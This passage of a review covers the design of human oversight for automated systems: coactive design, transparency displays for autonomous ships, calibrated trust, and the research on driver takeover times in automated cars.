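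*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes military planners who scheduled transport with software that generated options. The options were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. It helped to let the planners adjust the software's assumptions and add their own options, and they then considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone. The ten-level ladder has no rung for people and software producing options together, because at each level the computer either offers options or does not.

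Adaptive automation does not fully answer the complaint, because the designer still has to decide what should change and when, and work out how each change will affect everything else the operator and machine are doing.

In a later lecture, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) recommended levels for the concept phase, when a team is choosing among broad divisions of work. For detailed design and for testing prototypes, he recommended coactive design, the method that Johnson's group proposes instead of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, however, say that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts poorly, and that clinging to levels slows the search for something better. Sheridan, who co-wrote the original scale, commented that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective", and expected design to remain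 largely a matter of experience and trial and error.

Levels are still popular. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five new ones for AI that helps write software, and maps them onto Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Kaber's compromise is probably the best way to use levels. A team can use a level to describe roughly what it intends to build, but then needs another method to work out what the operator will see and do.

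### How coactive design works

A 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, cited in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), concluded that allocating work between operator and machine is fundamentally about exploring the trade-offs between alternative divisions. Coactive design, described in full by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues in *Coactive Design* (2014), is a procedure for laying out those alternatives.

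The method starts from capacity, which is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, from knowledge and skill to battery charge. A person or machine that lacks part of it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships that team members use to manage these dependencies. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning that help is required, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. Others are "soft", meaning that help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the handling of soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones.

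Help also creates new dependencies. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to get around obstacles, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. The method is therefore a cycle in which the team identifies the interdependencies, chooses and builds ways to support them, and checks how each addition has affected the rest of the system.

Interdependence analysis is the identification part, and it uses a table. The team breaks the task into subtasks and lists the capacities that each one needs, including sensing, interpretation, decisions and physical action. It then lists the possible arrangements, each with one performer and one or more supporters, and gives every entry a colour:

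| Colour | For the performer | For a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but too little | Has to help if the task is to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

A weak performer beside a capable supporter marks a place where the design should probably let one help the other. For each relationship that the team decides to support, it works out three kinds of requirement:

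- Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, and what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
- Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Observability and predictability overlap heavily with transparency, and directability adds the power to intervene. Johnson and colleagues want only as much of each as the chosen relationships between operator and machine need, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

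### An uncrewed boat meets another vessel

An operator on shore might supervise an uncrewed survey boat over a radio link. If a motor vessel approaches from the boat's port (left) side on a crossing course, the international collision regulations normally require that vessel to give way and the boat to hold its course. But if the vessel is fishing with nets or other gear that restricts its movements, the boat has to keep clear. A mistake about what the vessel is doing could therefore lead the boat to apply the wrong rule.

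The table below treats the boat as the performer and the operator as the supporter. The ratings are invented for illustration, and a real team would base them on trials.

| Subtask | Capacity needed | Boat performs | Operator supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the vessel | Radar and camera sensing | Yellow: misses some small craft | Yellow: might spot one on video |
| Predict how close it will pass | Calculation | Green | Red: adds nothing |
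| Determine whether it is fishing | Interpretation of images | Yellow: sometimes wrong | Yellow: often recognises fishing gear |
| Choose a manoeuvre | Knowledge of rules and nearby hazards | Yellow: ignores trailing nets | Yellow: can see that a path would cross them |
| Steer through the turn | Fast control | Green | Red: link is too slow and unreliable |

A complete analysis would add columns with the operator as performer. The radio link would limit steering to orange at best in those columns, so manual control from shore would be a poor main plan for this boat.

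The row on determining whether the vessel is fishing leads to several interface requirements. To help, the operator has to see the boat's sensor data. Suppose the vessels are approaching each other at 12 knots, the camera can make out fishing gear at 1.5 nautical miles, and the boat must begin any turn by 1 nautical mile. The vessels cover the half mile in between in two and a half minutes, and an operator who has to search through camera feeds could easily use up most of that time. The observability requirement is therefore a single view that opens automatically when the software is uncertain and shows an enlarged image of the vessel, its track, and the software's current classification.

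The operator also needs to know what will happen next, which is the predictability requirement. The display should show the boat's planned path, the time left to answer, and what the boat will do if the operator doesn't answer. A sensible default would be to keep clear of the other vessel, as if it were fishing.

The operator's answer then has to change the boat's behaviour. Buttons for "fishing" and "not fishing" would meet the directability requirement if they determined which rule the boat applied. The software should also keep the answer attached to that vessel, even if its own classification changes a few seconds later. Otherwise the answer would be lost, much as the car in the Tempe crash lost the pedestrian's track whenever it relabelled her.

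The row on choosing a manoeuvre also requires that the operator be able to see the planned path drawn over the chart and camera image, and to move the path away from the nets before the turn begins.

Once these features exist, the team has to check for new dependencies. The boat now relies on somebody being at the desk, so the operator's actions have to be observable to the boat too. If the system registers when the operator opens the question, the boat can start its default manoeuvre early if nobody has opened it.

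This small example shows two weaknesses of the method. First, the colours record what a person can do, which a team could easily mistake for what the person will keep doing through a whole shift. Both entries in the detection row are yellow, which suggests that the operator should help look for small craft, but in practice that would mean watching video for hours in case something rare appeared. It would be better to improve the boat's detection. Second, coactive design neglects robustness and security, according to *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024). A jammed radio link, for example, would affect every entry in the operator's column at once, but the table does not prompt the team to consider it.

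The example also shows that a system's level doesn't determine how much information its operator gets. This boat acts unless the operator replies in time, which puts it at about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. A boat that only flashed "vessel ahead" and allowed the same two and a half minutes would also be at level 6, but its operator would have almost no basis for an answer. Before the table could be drawn up, someone had to decide that the boat would steer itself and the operator would stay on shore, and levels are a reasonable tool for that earlier decision.

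### Evidence from the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The best-documented test of coactive design is the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013 as the first phase of its Robotics Challenge. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and open a valve, and drive a car. Each task had five versions, with 30 minutes for each attempt and a network delay of at least half a second. Twenty-six teams qualified. Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), used coactive design and won with 52 points out of 60, ahead of the runner-up's 39.

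DARPA restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, but IHMC accepted the penalty for using more so that its operator could stay involved. Its analysis showed that a person could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not write software for this. Instead, the operator placed a virtual hose on a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan. The operator could do little to help with balance because of a half-second delay, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable.

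The team learned its clearest lesson from trying to automate grasping the hose by replaying the recorded movements of a successful attempt. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it had a proper grip and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator step through the sequence and preview each movement, but the operator could respond to a bad movement only by aborting and starting again. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

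In the five hose runs, the team used about 50 of these recorded sequences. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight. At that failure rate of about 16%, a run of ten sequences would have about a 17% chance of finishing without a failure, if failures were independent, so recovery was essential to the score.

A backup control for individual joints was just as important. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, but had to control individual joints for the rest. Johnson and colleagues report that the team would have failed three of the five runs without this option. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might well have removed joint control.

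These results are good evidence that operators need to be able to see, predict and correct what a robot does, but much weaker evidence for the method that led the team to build features for this. IHMC also had its own walking software, engineers and operators, and any of these could explain part of the 13-point lead. The method's inventors were on the winning team, and no comparable team built a system for the same robot without the method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. In their view, the method adds criteria for judging such features and a repeatable way to find them.

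IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. This is consistent with the team's explanation that its advantage lay in recovering from trouble, but it does not show where that ability came from. The competition also differed from most oversight work because its operators were experts who gave one robot their full attention for half an hour at a time, and falls in simulation caused no damage.

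IHMC used coactive design again for its operator interface in the 2015 finals, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), and finished second. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies interdependence analysis to a robot opening a door, using colours to show which parts of the process are unreliable. Continued use suggests that engineers find the method helpful, but a proper test would compare similar teams with the same machine and task, only some of them using coactive design.

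### Allocation decisions on a warship

Frizell and Weir describe a warship that would run largely by itself with a small crew on board. They rate each of its systems separately, using a version of the SAE scale for road vehicles. As in the SAE scale, the operator is in control up to level 2, and only level 5 automation works in all conditions. Their level 3 demands more of the operator than SAE's, because the operator has to monitor the automation as well as be ready to take over on request. They advise navies to avoid levels 3 and 4 where possible.

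Designers first have to decide where a task begins and ends. Suppose several operators each control one subtask under a team leader, and the navy automates two of their posts. If the two machines still need occasional help, one of the remaining operators will end up monitoring both. Nobody planned this job, and the designers may believe that the two functions they created are autonomous.

Designers also have to decide who takes over after battle damage. A self-driving car that is about to leave its approved area can warn the driver in advance, or pull over if the driver isn't ready, but a warship that has just been hit has neither option. The person who steps in faces the usual handicaps of a sudden takeover, and their main duty may be a different job.

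Adding a second automatic system to recover from failures of the first may not solve this. If the backup is overwhelmed too, the operator has to take over later, with more damage to deal with and less understanding of how it happened.

Frizell and Weir propose either keeping the operator in control of a task or automating all of it, so that no plan depends on human intervention, even when the automation fails. They consider full automation acceptable if the ship can manage without the system, or if failure is so unlikely that the benefits outweigh the risk.

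Frizell and Weir's advice is based on known human limits, without any trial of the alternatives, and it may be too strict. The survey boat would count as level 4 because it sometimes needs help, but it keeps clear by default, so a missing answer should delay it rather than cause a collision. If the same boat held its course until somebody replied, their warning would apply in full. A rule that safety must never depend on the operator intervening at short notice would keep most of the benefit of their advice and still allow the operator to help.

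Many tasks on a damaged warship have no such default, because waiting or backing away can make things worse. For these tasks, designers have to choose between level 2 and level 5, and level 2 requires enough people on board who practise the work. Reducing the crew is one of the main reasons for automating a warship, so a navy that follows the advice may cut fewer posts than it had hoped.

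## What does an operator need to be shown?

An operator can correct a machine only after noticing that it is doing something wrong. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby calls it an automation surprise when a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator thinks the system is in one mode when it is in another.

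On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in the dark. Its pilots set the descent with a knob that controlled the angle in degrees in one mode and the vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute in the other. The approach called for an angle of about 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at that speed. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

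The window above the knob would have read −3.3 for the angle and −33 for the vertical speed. The display was accurate and labelled the mode, but two very different descents looked almost the same on it. French investigators could not establish for certain what had happened, but confusion between the two modes was one of their main explanations. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits, so −33 became −3300.

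Cockpit automation can change mode without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, and a pilot who is looking elsewhere may miss the change. Pilots surprised in this way typically ask what the automation is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings reviewed such problems in a 1997 chapter on automation surprises.

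Transparency should answer these three questions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that the word also has a nearly opposite meaning. Engineers who build remotely controlled robots sometimes call a system transparent if the operator can forget that it is there and feel present at the distant site. An operator who oversees a machine instead needs to see what is happening inside it.

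### What a ship would display before a turn

The most widely used model of transparency comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) lists what a display has to provide for each of the three parts of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account. Level 3 adds the outcome it predicts, the chance of success and any uncertainty about the prediction.

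Imagine a crewless cargo ship heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, five nautical miles away on its starboard (right) bow, is heading west at the same speed. The collision regulations require the cargo ship to keep clear, and its software plans to turn. The display might include:

| Level | Question | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Turning 30° to starboard in 2 minutes. The chart shows the old track, the new track and every vessel that the software has detected. |
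| 2 | Why? | The other ship is crossing from starboard, so this ship gives way. Without a turn they would pass 0.2 nautical miles apart. |
| 3 | What next? | Passes behind the other ship at 0.9 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, then returns to its track. If the other ship slows by 2 knots, the distance falls to 0.7. |

Each level can expose different mistakes. At level 1, an operator who can see a fishing boat on camera may notice that the software has missed it, because the chart has no mark for it. Level 2 would show if the software had applied the wrong rule. Level 3 would help if the new track led towards shallow water, or if the other ship was likely to slow down.

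The boundaries between levels are not sharp. For example, the 0.2 miles in the second row is both a prediction and the reason for the turn. Researchers have divided the levels differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Chen and colleagues don't require all three levels at once. They suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough for a decision when time is short.

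### Choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model in a simulated defence task in which participants directed uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and the participant chose between them. Each person completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage. The third added uncertainties, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

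The recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because the software did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports how often participants accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones. The last column below combines these two rates, weighted five to three to match the ratio of right to wrong recommendations.

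| Display | Accepted when right | Rejected when wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the plans did little better than the 63% that a participant would have scored by accepting every recommendation without reading anything. Showing reasons helped people both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice. Showing uncertainty helped them a good deal in rejecting bad advice but made almost no difference to their acceptance of good advice. Response time and workload did not increase.

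Researchers call accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting right advice "disuse". Misuse fell from 45% to 19% and disuse from 24% to 11% between the first display and the third. A display that simply made people more suspicious would have reduced misuse but increased disuse.

These are impressive results, but the conditions favoured transparency. Participants saw a wrong recommendation every few minutes, so they had good reason to read the display. The information explaining the recommendations was also always accurate. An operator whose system is wrong once in several thousand decisions might well stop reading its explanations, as people stop checking other reliable automation.

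Similar experiments gave less consistent results. In one that Bhaskara reviews, participants monitored a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. They understood and anticipated the robot best when the display included its predictions. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than those of people who saw less information. *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, a 2016 evaluation of another interface for uncrewed vehicles, reported that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, even though operators performed better. A design team that relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove a feature that improves performance.

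### Calibrated trust and displays of confidence

Operators need calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants, because overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse. Many studies of transparency measure whether it increases trust, but Chen and colleagues did not expect it to, because an operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

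A system's average reliability is a poor guide to any particular decision. A collision avoidance aid might make 500 recommendations in open water, of which 99% are right, and 100 in crowded water, of which 75% are right. Overall, 95% are right. An operator who knows only the average would have to check all 600 recommendations to look for the 30 wrong ones. If the display reports the aid's lower confidence in crowded water, the operator can check just those 100 and have a chance of catching 25 of the 30 errors.

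How confident an operator must be before accepting the aid's advice depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the aid is right, *M* the harm from misuse (accepting wrong advice) and *D* the harm from disuse (rejecting right advice). Accepting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*M* and rejecting has an expected harm of *pD*, so accepting is better when *p* > *M*/(*M* + *D*). If misuse is nine times as harmful as disuse, the threshold is 90%. The operator should then accept the aid's advice in open water, but should not accept it in crowded water without a further check.

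Showing the operator a confidence score only works if the score is accurate. Software that has not detected a fishing boat won't lower its confidence because of the boat. The errors that most need human attention may therefore come with a high confidence score.

Operators also have to use the figure, and in one experiment they apparently did not. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, gave participants a highly reliable but imperfect aid for a simple ship collision avoidance task. Some of its recommendations came with a confidence score that reflected the situation's actual difficulty. Following the aid made passing distances safer, but the scores neither increased compliance overall nor made the manoeuvres safer.

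Showing uncertainty helped in Mercado's experiment but not in this one, possibly because it was presented in a different form. A statement that fog may affect a vehicle's speed gives the operator something specific to check against other information, whereas a score of 70% gives a reason to worry without indicating where to look. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess, but designers could easily test it by presenting the same uncertainty in both forms.

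### When explanations make people accept bad advice

Julia Wright and colleagues used a simulated convoy task to test whether explanations could reduce automation bias. Software sometimes recommended a change of route, which the operator could accept or refuse. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and accepted wrong recommendations less often. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. According to Bhaskara, this extra detail cancelled the benefit, and the third group accepted wrong recommendations about as readily as the first.

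The display showed the age of a report but did not help the operator decide whether, for example, an hour-old report of fog still held. The researchers thought that this ambiguity had encouraged complacency. In a follow-up experiment in which operators had more information about their surroundings, access to the software's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and individual differences mattered more.

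An explanation can also persuade people simply by being there. In a 2021 study led by Gagan Bansal, participants judged the sentiment of product reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The participants had no ship or vehicle to watch, but they had to decide whether to accept the AI's answer, much as an operator has to decide whether to approve a manoeuvre.

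*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) found that people followed an imperfect collision avoidance aid more often, and performed better, if the instructions had told them which features of the situation the aid used. This is useful to a designer who wants people to use a reliable aid, but it does not show that they became better at telling good advice from bad.

If an aid is right 90% of the time and operators accept 80% of its advice, whether right or wrong, they make the correct decision in 74% of cases. If an explanation raises their acceptance of both right and wrong advice to 95%, they are correct in 86% of cases, but they catch only 5% of the aid's errors, down from 20%. An experiment therefore has to report separately how often operators accept right and wrong advice, as Mercado's did.

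### Experiments with ship navigators

Research on ships has recently moved from student participants to working navigators. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis, describes how one set of displays was developed. The project began with observations on the bridge and interviews with 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision. Five navigators then helped develop the displays in workshops.

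In the experiment that followed, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much they revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

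Navigators had better situation awareness when the display showed them more about the system, and their mental workload did not rise. Complex traffic made nearly everything harder at every level of transparency, but transparency kept up navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn that the design should be extended to time-critical uses only with care. The experiment measured how well navigators understood the system. They need that understanding to stop a bad manoeuvre, but it does not guarantee that they would stop one.

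In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve awareness at all three levels, and the team noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Showing operators a plausible plan clearly may make them less likely to act.

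#### Comparing a manoeuvre with its alternatives

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display to answer such questions. It shows the ship's original track, the proposed track and one alternative on a chart, and gives one short reason for preferring the proposed track to each of the other two.

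The planner adds up several penalties for each possible track, including those for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and deviation from the planned course, and proposes the track with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software compares the proposal's penalties with those of an alternative, one by one. It picks the penalty on which the proposal has the biggest advantage and translates it into something a navigator can use, such as a passing distance.

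For the cargo ship in the earlier example, the costs might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Cost | Proposed 30° turn | 15° turn | No turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Breach of the regulations | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Deviation from course | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The proposal's biggest advantage over the 15° turn is lower collision risk, so the display would show that the ship will pass at 0.9 nautical miles rather than 0.4. This message is short, relevant and true to the planner's calculation.

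It is also one-sided, because the method considers only the costs on which the proposal wins. The 15° turn deviates less from the course, but the explanation can never mention this or any other point against the proposal. Given the evidence that explanations persuade, it would be safer to include the alternative's biggest advantage too. An operator who knows that the ship is already late, or that there are nets along the longer route, could then weigh the two options.

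Four experienced deck officers tried the display on video recordings of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind. They rated it as useful for understanding the system, and especially liked having an alternative to compare, but were less sure that it gave them enough information to make a decision. It also seemed to increase their workload. One said that in the simplest encounter the drawn track was enough explanation, while another thought the reasons could save time when several ships were involved.

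Three of the four navigators rejected the proposal in an encounter with two oncoming vessels. They wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that the regulations would not normally allow. Explaining the proposed track further would not have helped much, because the planner could not take such an agreement into account. Four people are far too few for firm conclusions, as Jose and colleagues acknowledge by calling the study exploratory, but this disagreement is more informative than the ratings because it shows something that navigators do and the system can't.

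#### What seafarers expect

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey of a larger group, with 66 complete responses from seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents assessed a clear encounter and an ambiguous one, first from charts alone and then with a simulated assistant that showed its decision and the importance of speed and rudder.

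Respondents' trust was cautious and almost identical in both situations. On average they found the assistant easy to understand but said that it had not changed what they intended to do. That is unsurprising, since the assistant never gave wrong advice and most respondents had already judged the situation correctly. For the same reason, the survey can't show whether their trust was calibrated. In their comments, some worried about faulty sensors and GPS interference, and others worried that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. Differences in trust between age groups and levels of experience were not statistically significant.

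### Does more transparency always help?

In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Transparency usually improved decisions about a machine's proposals, and only two studies found an increase in workload. But nine experiments measured situation awareness, and several of these found no improvement. Twelve of the 17 recruited students or other non-specialists, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

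The results can also depend on how awareness is measured. In one of the experiments, participants' awareness improved on a test of factual questions about the situation, but not in their own ratings. Self-ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness, so the factual test probably deserves more weight.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed what small automatic devices such as controllers and safety interlocks were doing, and the crews performed better. In the third, displays showed the progress of software that carried out whole procedures, and the benefit disappeared. According to the 2022 review, crews with these displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

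Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to software that acts more like an agent. The layout may also explain their results, because it changed along with the automation. In the first two studies, much of the information appeared next to the components it described, where the crew would look anyway. In the third it was on separate screens, so reading about the software may have taken time away from looking at the plant. Designers can reduce this competition for attention by putting the information in the main display, as ecological interface design does by drawing a system's limits as shapes.

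There is too little evidence on time pressure. Mercado's participants were no slower when given more information, but the ship navigators were slower, as were participants in one of the route-planning experiments that Bhaskara reviews. As of 2017, nobody had tested Chen's suggestion that people in a hurry need to see only the action and the outcome. Scali and Macredie argue in *Shared Mental Models as A Way of Managing Transparency* that a complex, fast-changing environment limits what any transparency display can achieve, because people and machines can exchange only a limited amount of information in the time available.

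Whether a delay matters depends on the vehicle. An operator can safely spend an extra 20 seconds reading if a ship will not turn for two minutes. In the Tempe crash, even an attentive driver would have had too little time to read one sentence of reasoning and act on it. A road vehicle has to show its planned actions well before anything goes wrong, or use a signal that needs no reading.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, examined 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by operators cluster around emergencies and handovers of control. On ships too, operators have the least time to read about the situation when they are taking over and have the most to learn.

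### Displays that adapt to the operator

A display could show more or less information as the operator's needs change. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who regularly work with robots. They reject the common assumption that the operator should know everything at all times. When a capable robot is doing an easy job, its operator can safely know very little, and extra information may only cause overload or unnecessary interventions. When conditions get harder, the same operator needs to know much more.

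Zhang and colleagues propose a display for ships that estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts which explanations it shows and when. The estimate could come from brain activity, among other measurements. An overloaded operator might see only the planned track and the closest passing distance, and get the reasons later. Estimating the operator's state is harder than detecting stress because, according to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people make more errors both when they are bored and when they are overloaded.

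The main objection to an adaptive display is that it is another automated system that can surprise its operator. If it shows no reason for a turn, there may be nothing unusual to explain, or the software may have hidden the reason because it classified the operator as too busy. The operator can't tell which without knowing the display's current mode, so the display can cause the same kind of confusion that transparency was meant to prevent. Operators also can't rely on glancing at a familiar place on the screen if information moves or disappears.

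Errors in the estimate make this worse. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 5% of a watch, and the software detects 90% of that time but wrongly reports overload during 10% of the rest. It would simplify the display for 14% of the watch, and for about two-thirds of that time the operator would not be overloaded. The hidden information could include what the operator needed to catch a mistake.

A simpler option is to show explanations when the operator asks for them. Jose and colleagues suggest this, and three of the four officers in their study wanted to choose the alternative track themselves. On-demand explanations keep the display predictable, but they rely on operators to realise that they need one, and those who trust the system too much are the least likely to ask.

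Designers could also tie changes in the display to the traffic instead of the operator's mental state. The ship's planned track, its predicted passing distance and the vessels it has detected would always appear in the same places. The reasons would appear automatically when, say, the planned turn affected more than one vessel, and on request at other times. The operator could learn this rule in a minute, and would know something was wrong if two ships were close ahead and no reasons appeared.

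## How quickly can an operator take over?

An operator who sees that a machine is about to make a mistake still has to act in time. Most research on how quickly operators respond concerns cars. Cars that drive themselves under limited conditions issue a takeover request, a signal asking the driver to assume control.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads, and roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The takeover has six steps:

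| Step | What the driver does | What an experiment can record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the request | First glance away from the page |
| Look | Checks the road and mirrors | Gaze direction |
| Understand | Realises that the lane is closed and a lorry is alongside | Very little, except by asking |
| Decide | Chooses to brake instead of changing lane | Only the resulting manoeuvre |
| Act | Brakes | Pedal and wheel positions |
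| Regain stable control | Holds speed and lane position steadily | Steering and lane position, compared with manual driving |

The steps of a takeover overlap, and drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand what is happening. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another. They suggest that this movement is closer to a reflex. If it depended on understanding the scene, it should take longer when the scene is complicated.

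Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This is a better measure than timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel, but a startled driver can jerk the wheel that far without meaning to.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

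In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds to deal with a hazard after a period of automated driving. According to *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), these drivers did worse than people who had been driving manually. Among other problems, they steered late, strayed out of their lane, and manoeuvred with two to three times the acceleration. They had to put their hands on the wheel and find the hazard within the same few seconds, while the manual drivers were already prepared.

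In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers with 26 drivers, who either read a newspaper or monitored the system in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, and drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower on average, and their times varied more. All the drivers had given up control for less than a minute, so a driver who has been reading for an hour might take longer still.

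*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of the evidence. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Each average is for a whole group under one set of conditions, so the slowest individuals took longer than their group's average.

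The longest average came from an experiment in which the request began a 60-second countdown. Those drivers were not necessarily incapable of responding faster. People with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, which is usually sensible. Comparisons within studies show what else matters:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
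| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is better supported, and it suggests that many published averages underestimate takeover times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, which gave them practice that a car owner may lack after months without a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

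#### Why the average is a poor design target

Most takeover times are short and close together, but a few are much longer. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12, the average is 3 seconds. A car that allows 4 seconds gives drivers a second more than the average, but the tenth driver still runs out of time.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported average takeover times exclude participants who never respond. They add that crash risk depends on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that they cannot determine from their own analysis how much time is safe.

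#### An earlier request on a test track

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Pipkorn and colleagues later ran an experiment on a test track with 48 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Participants in the automated conditions thought the car was driving itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it with a hidden second wheel and pedals.

After half an hour, 17 participants received a request to take over 9 seconds before the car would reach a stationary balloon car, and 16 received it 18 seconds before. The other 15 steered themselves and used adaptive cruise control. A vehicle ahead hid the balloon car, then pulled out of the lane about 3 seconds before impact.

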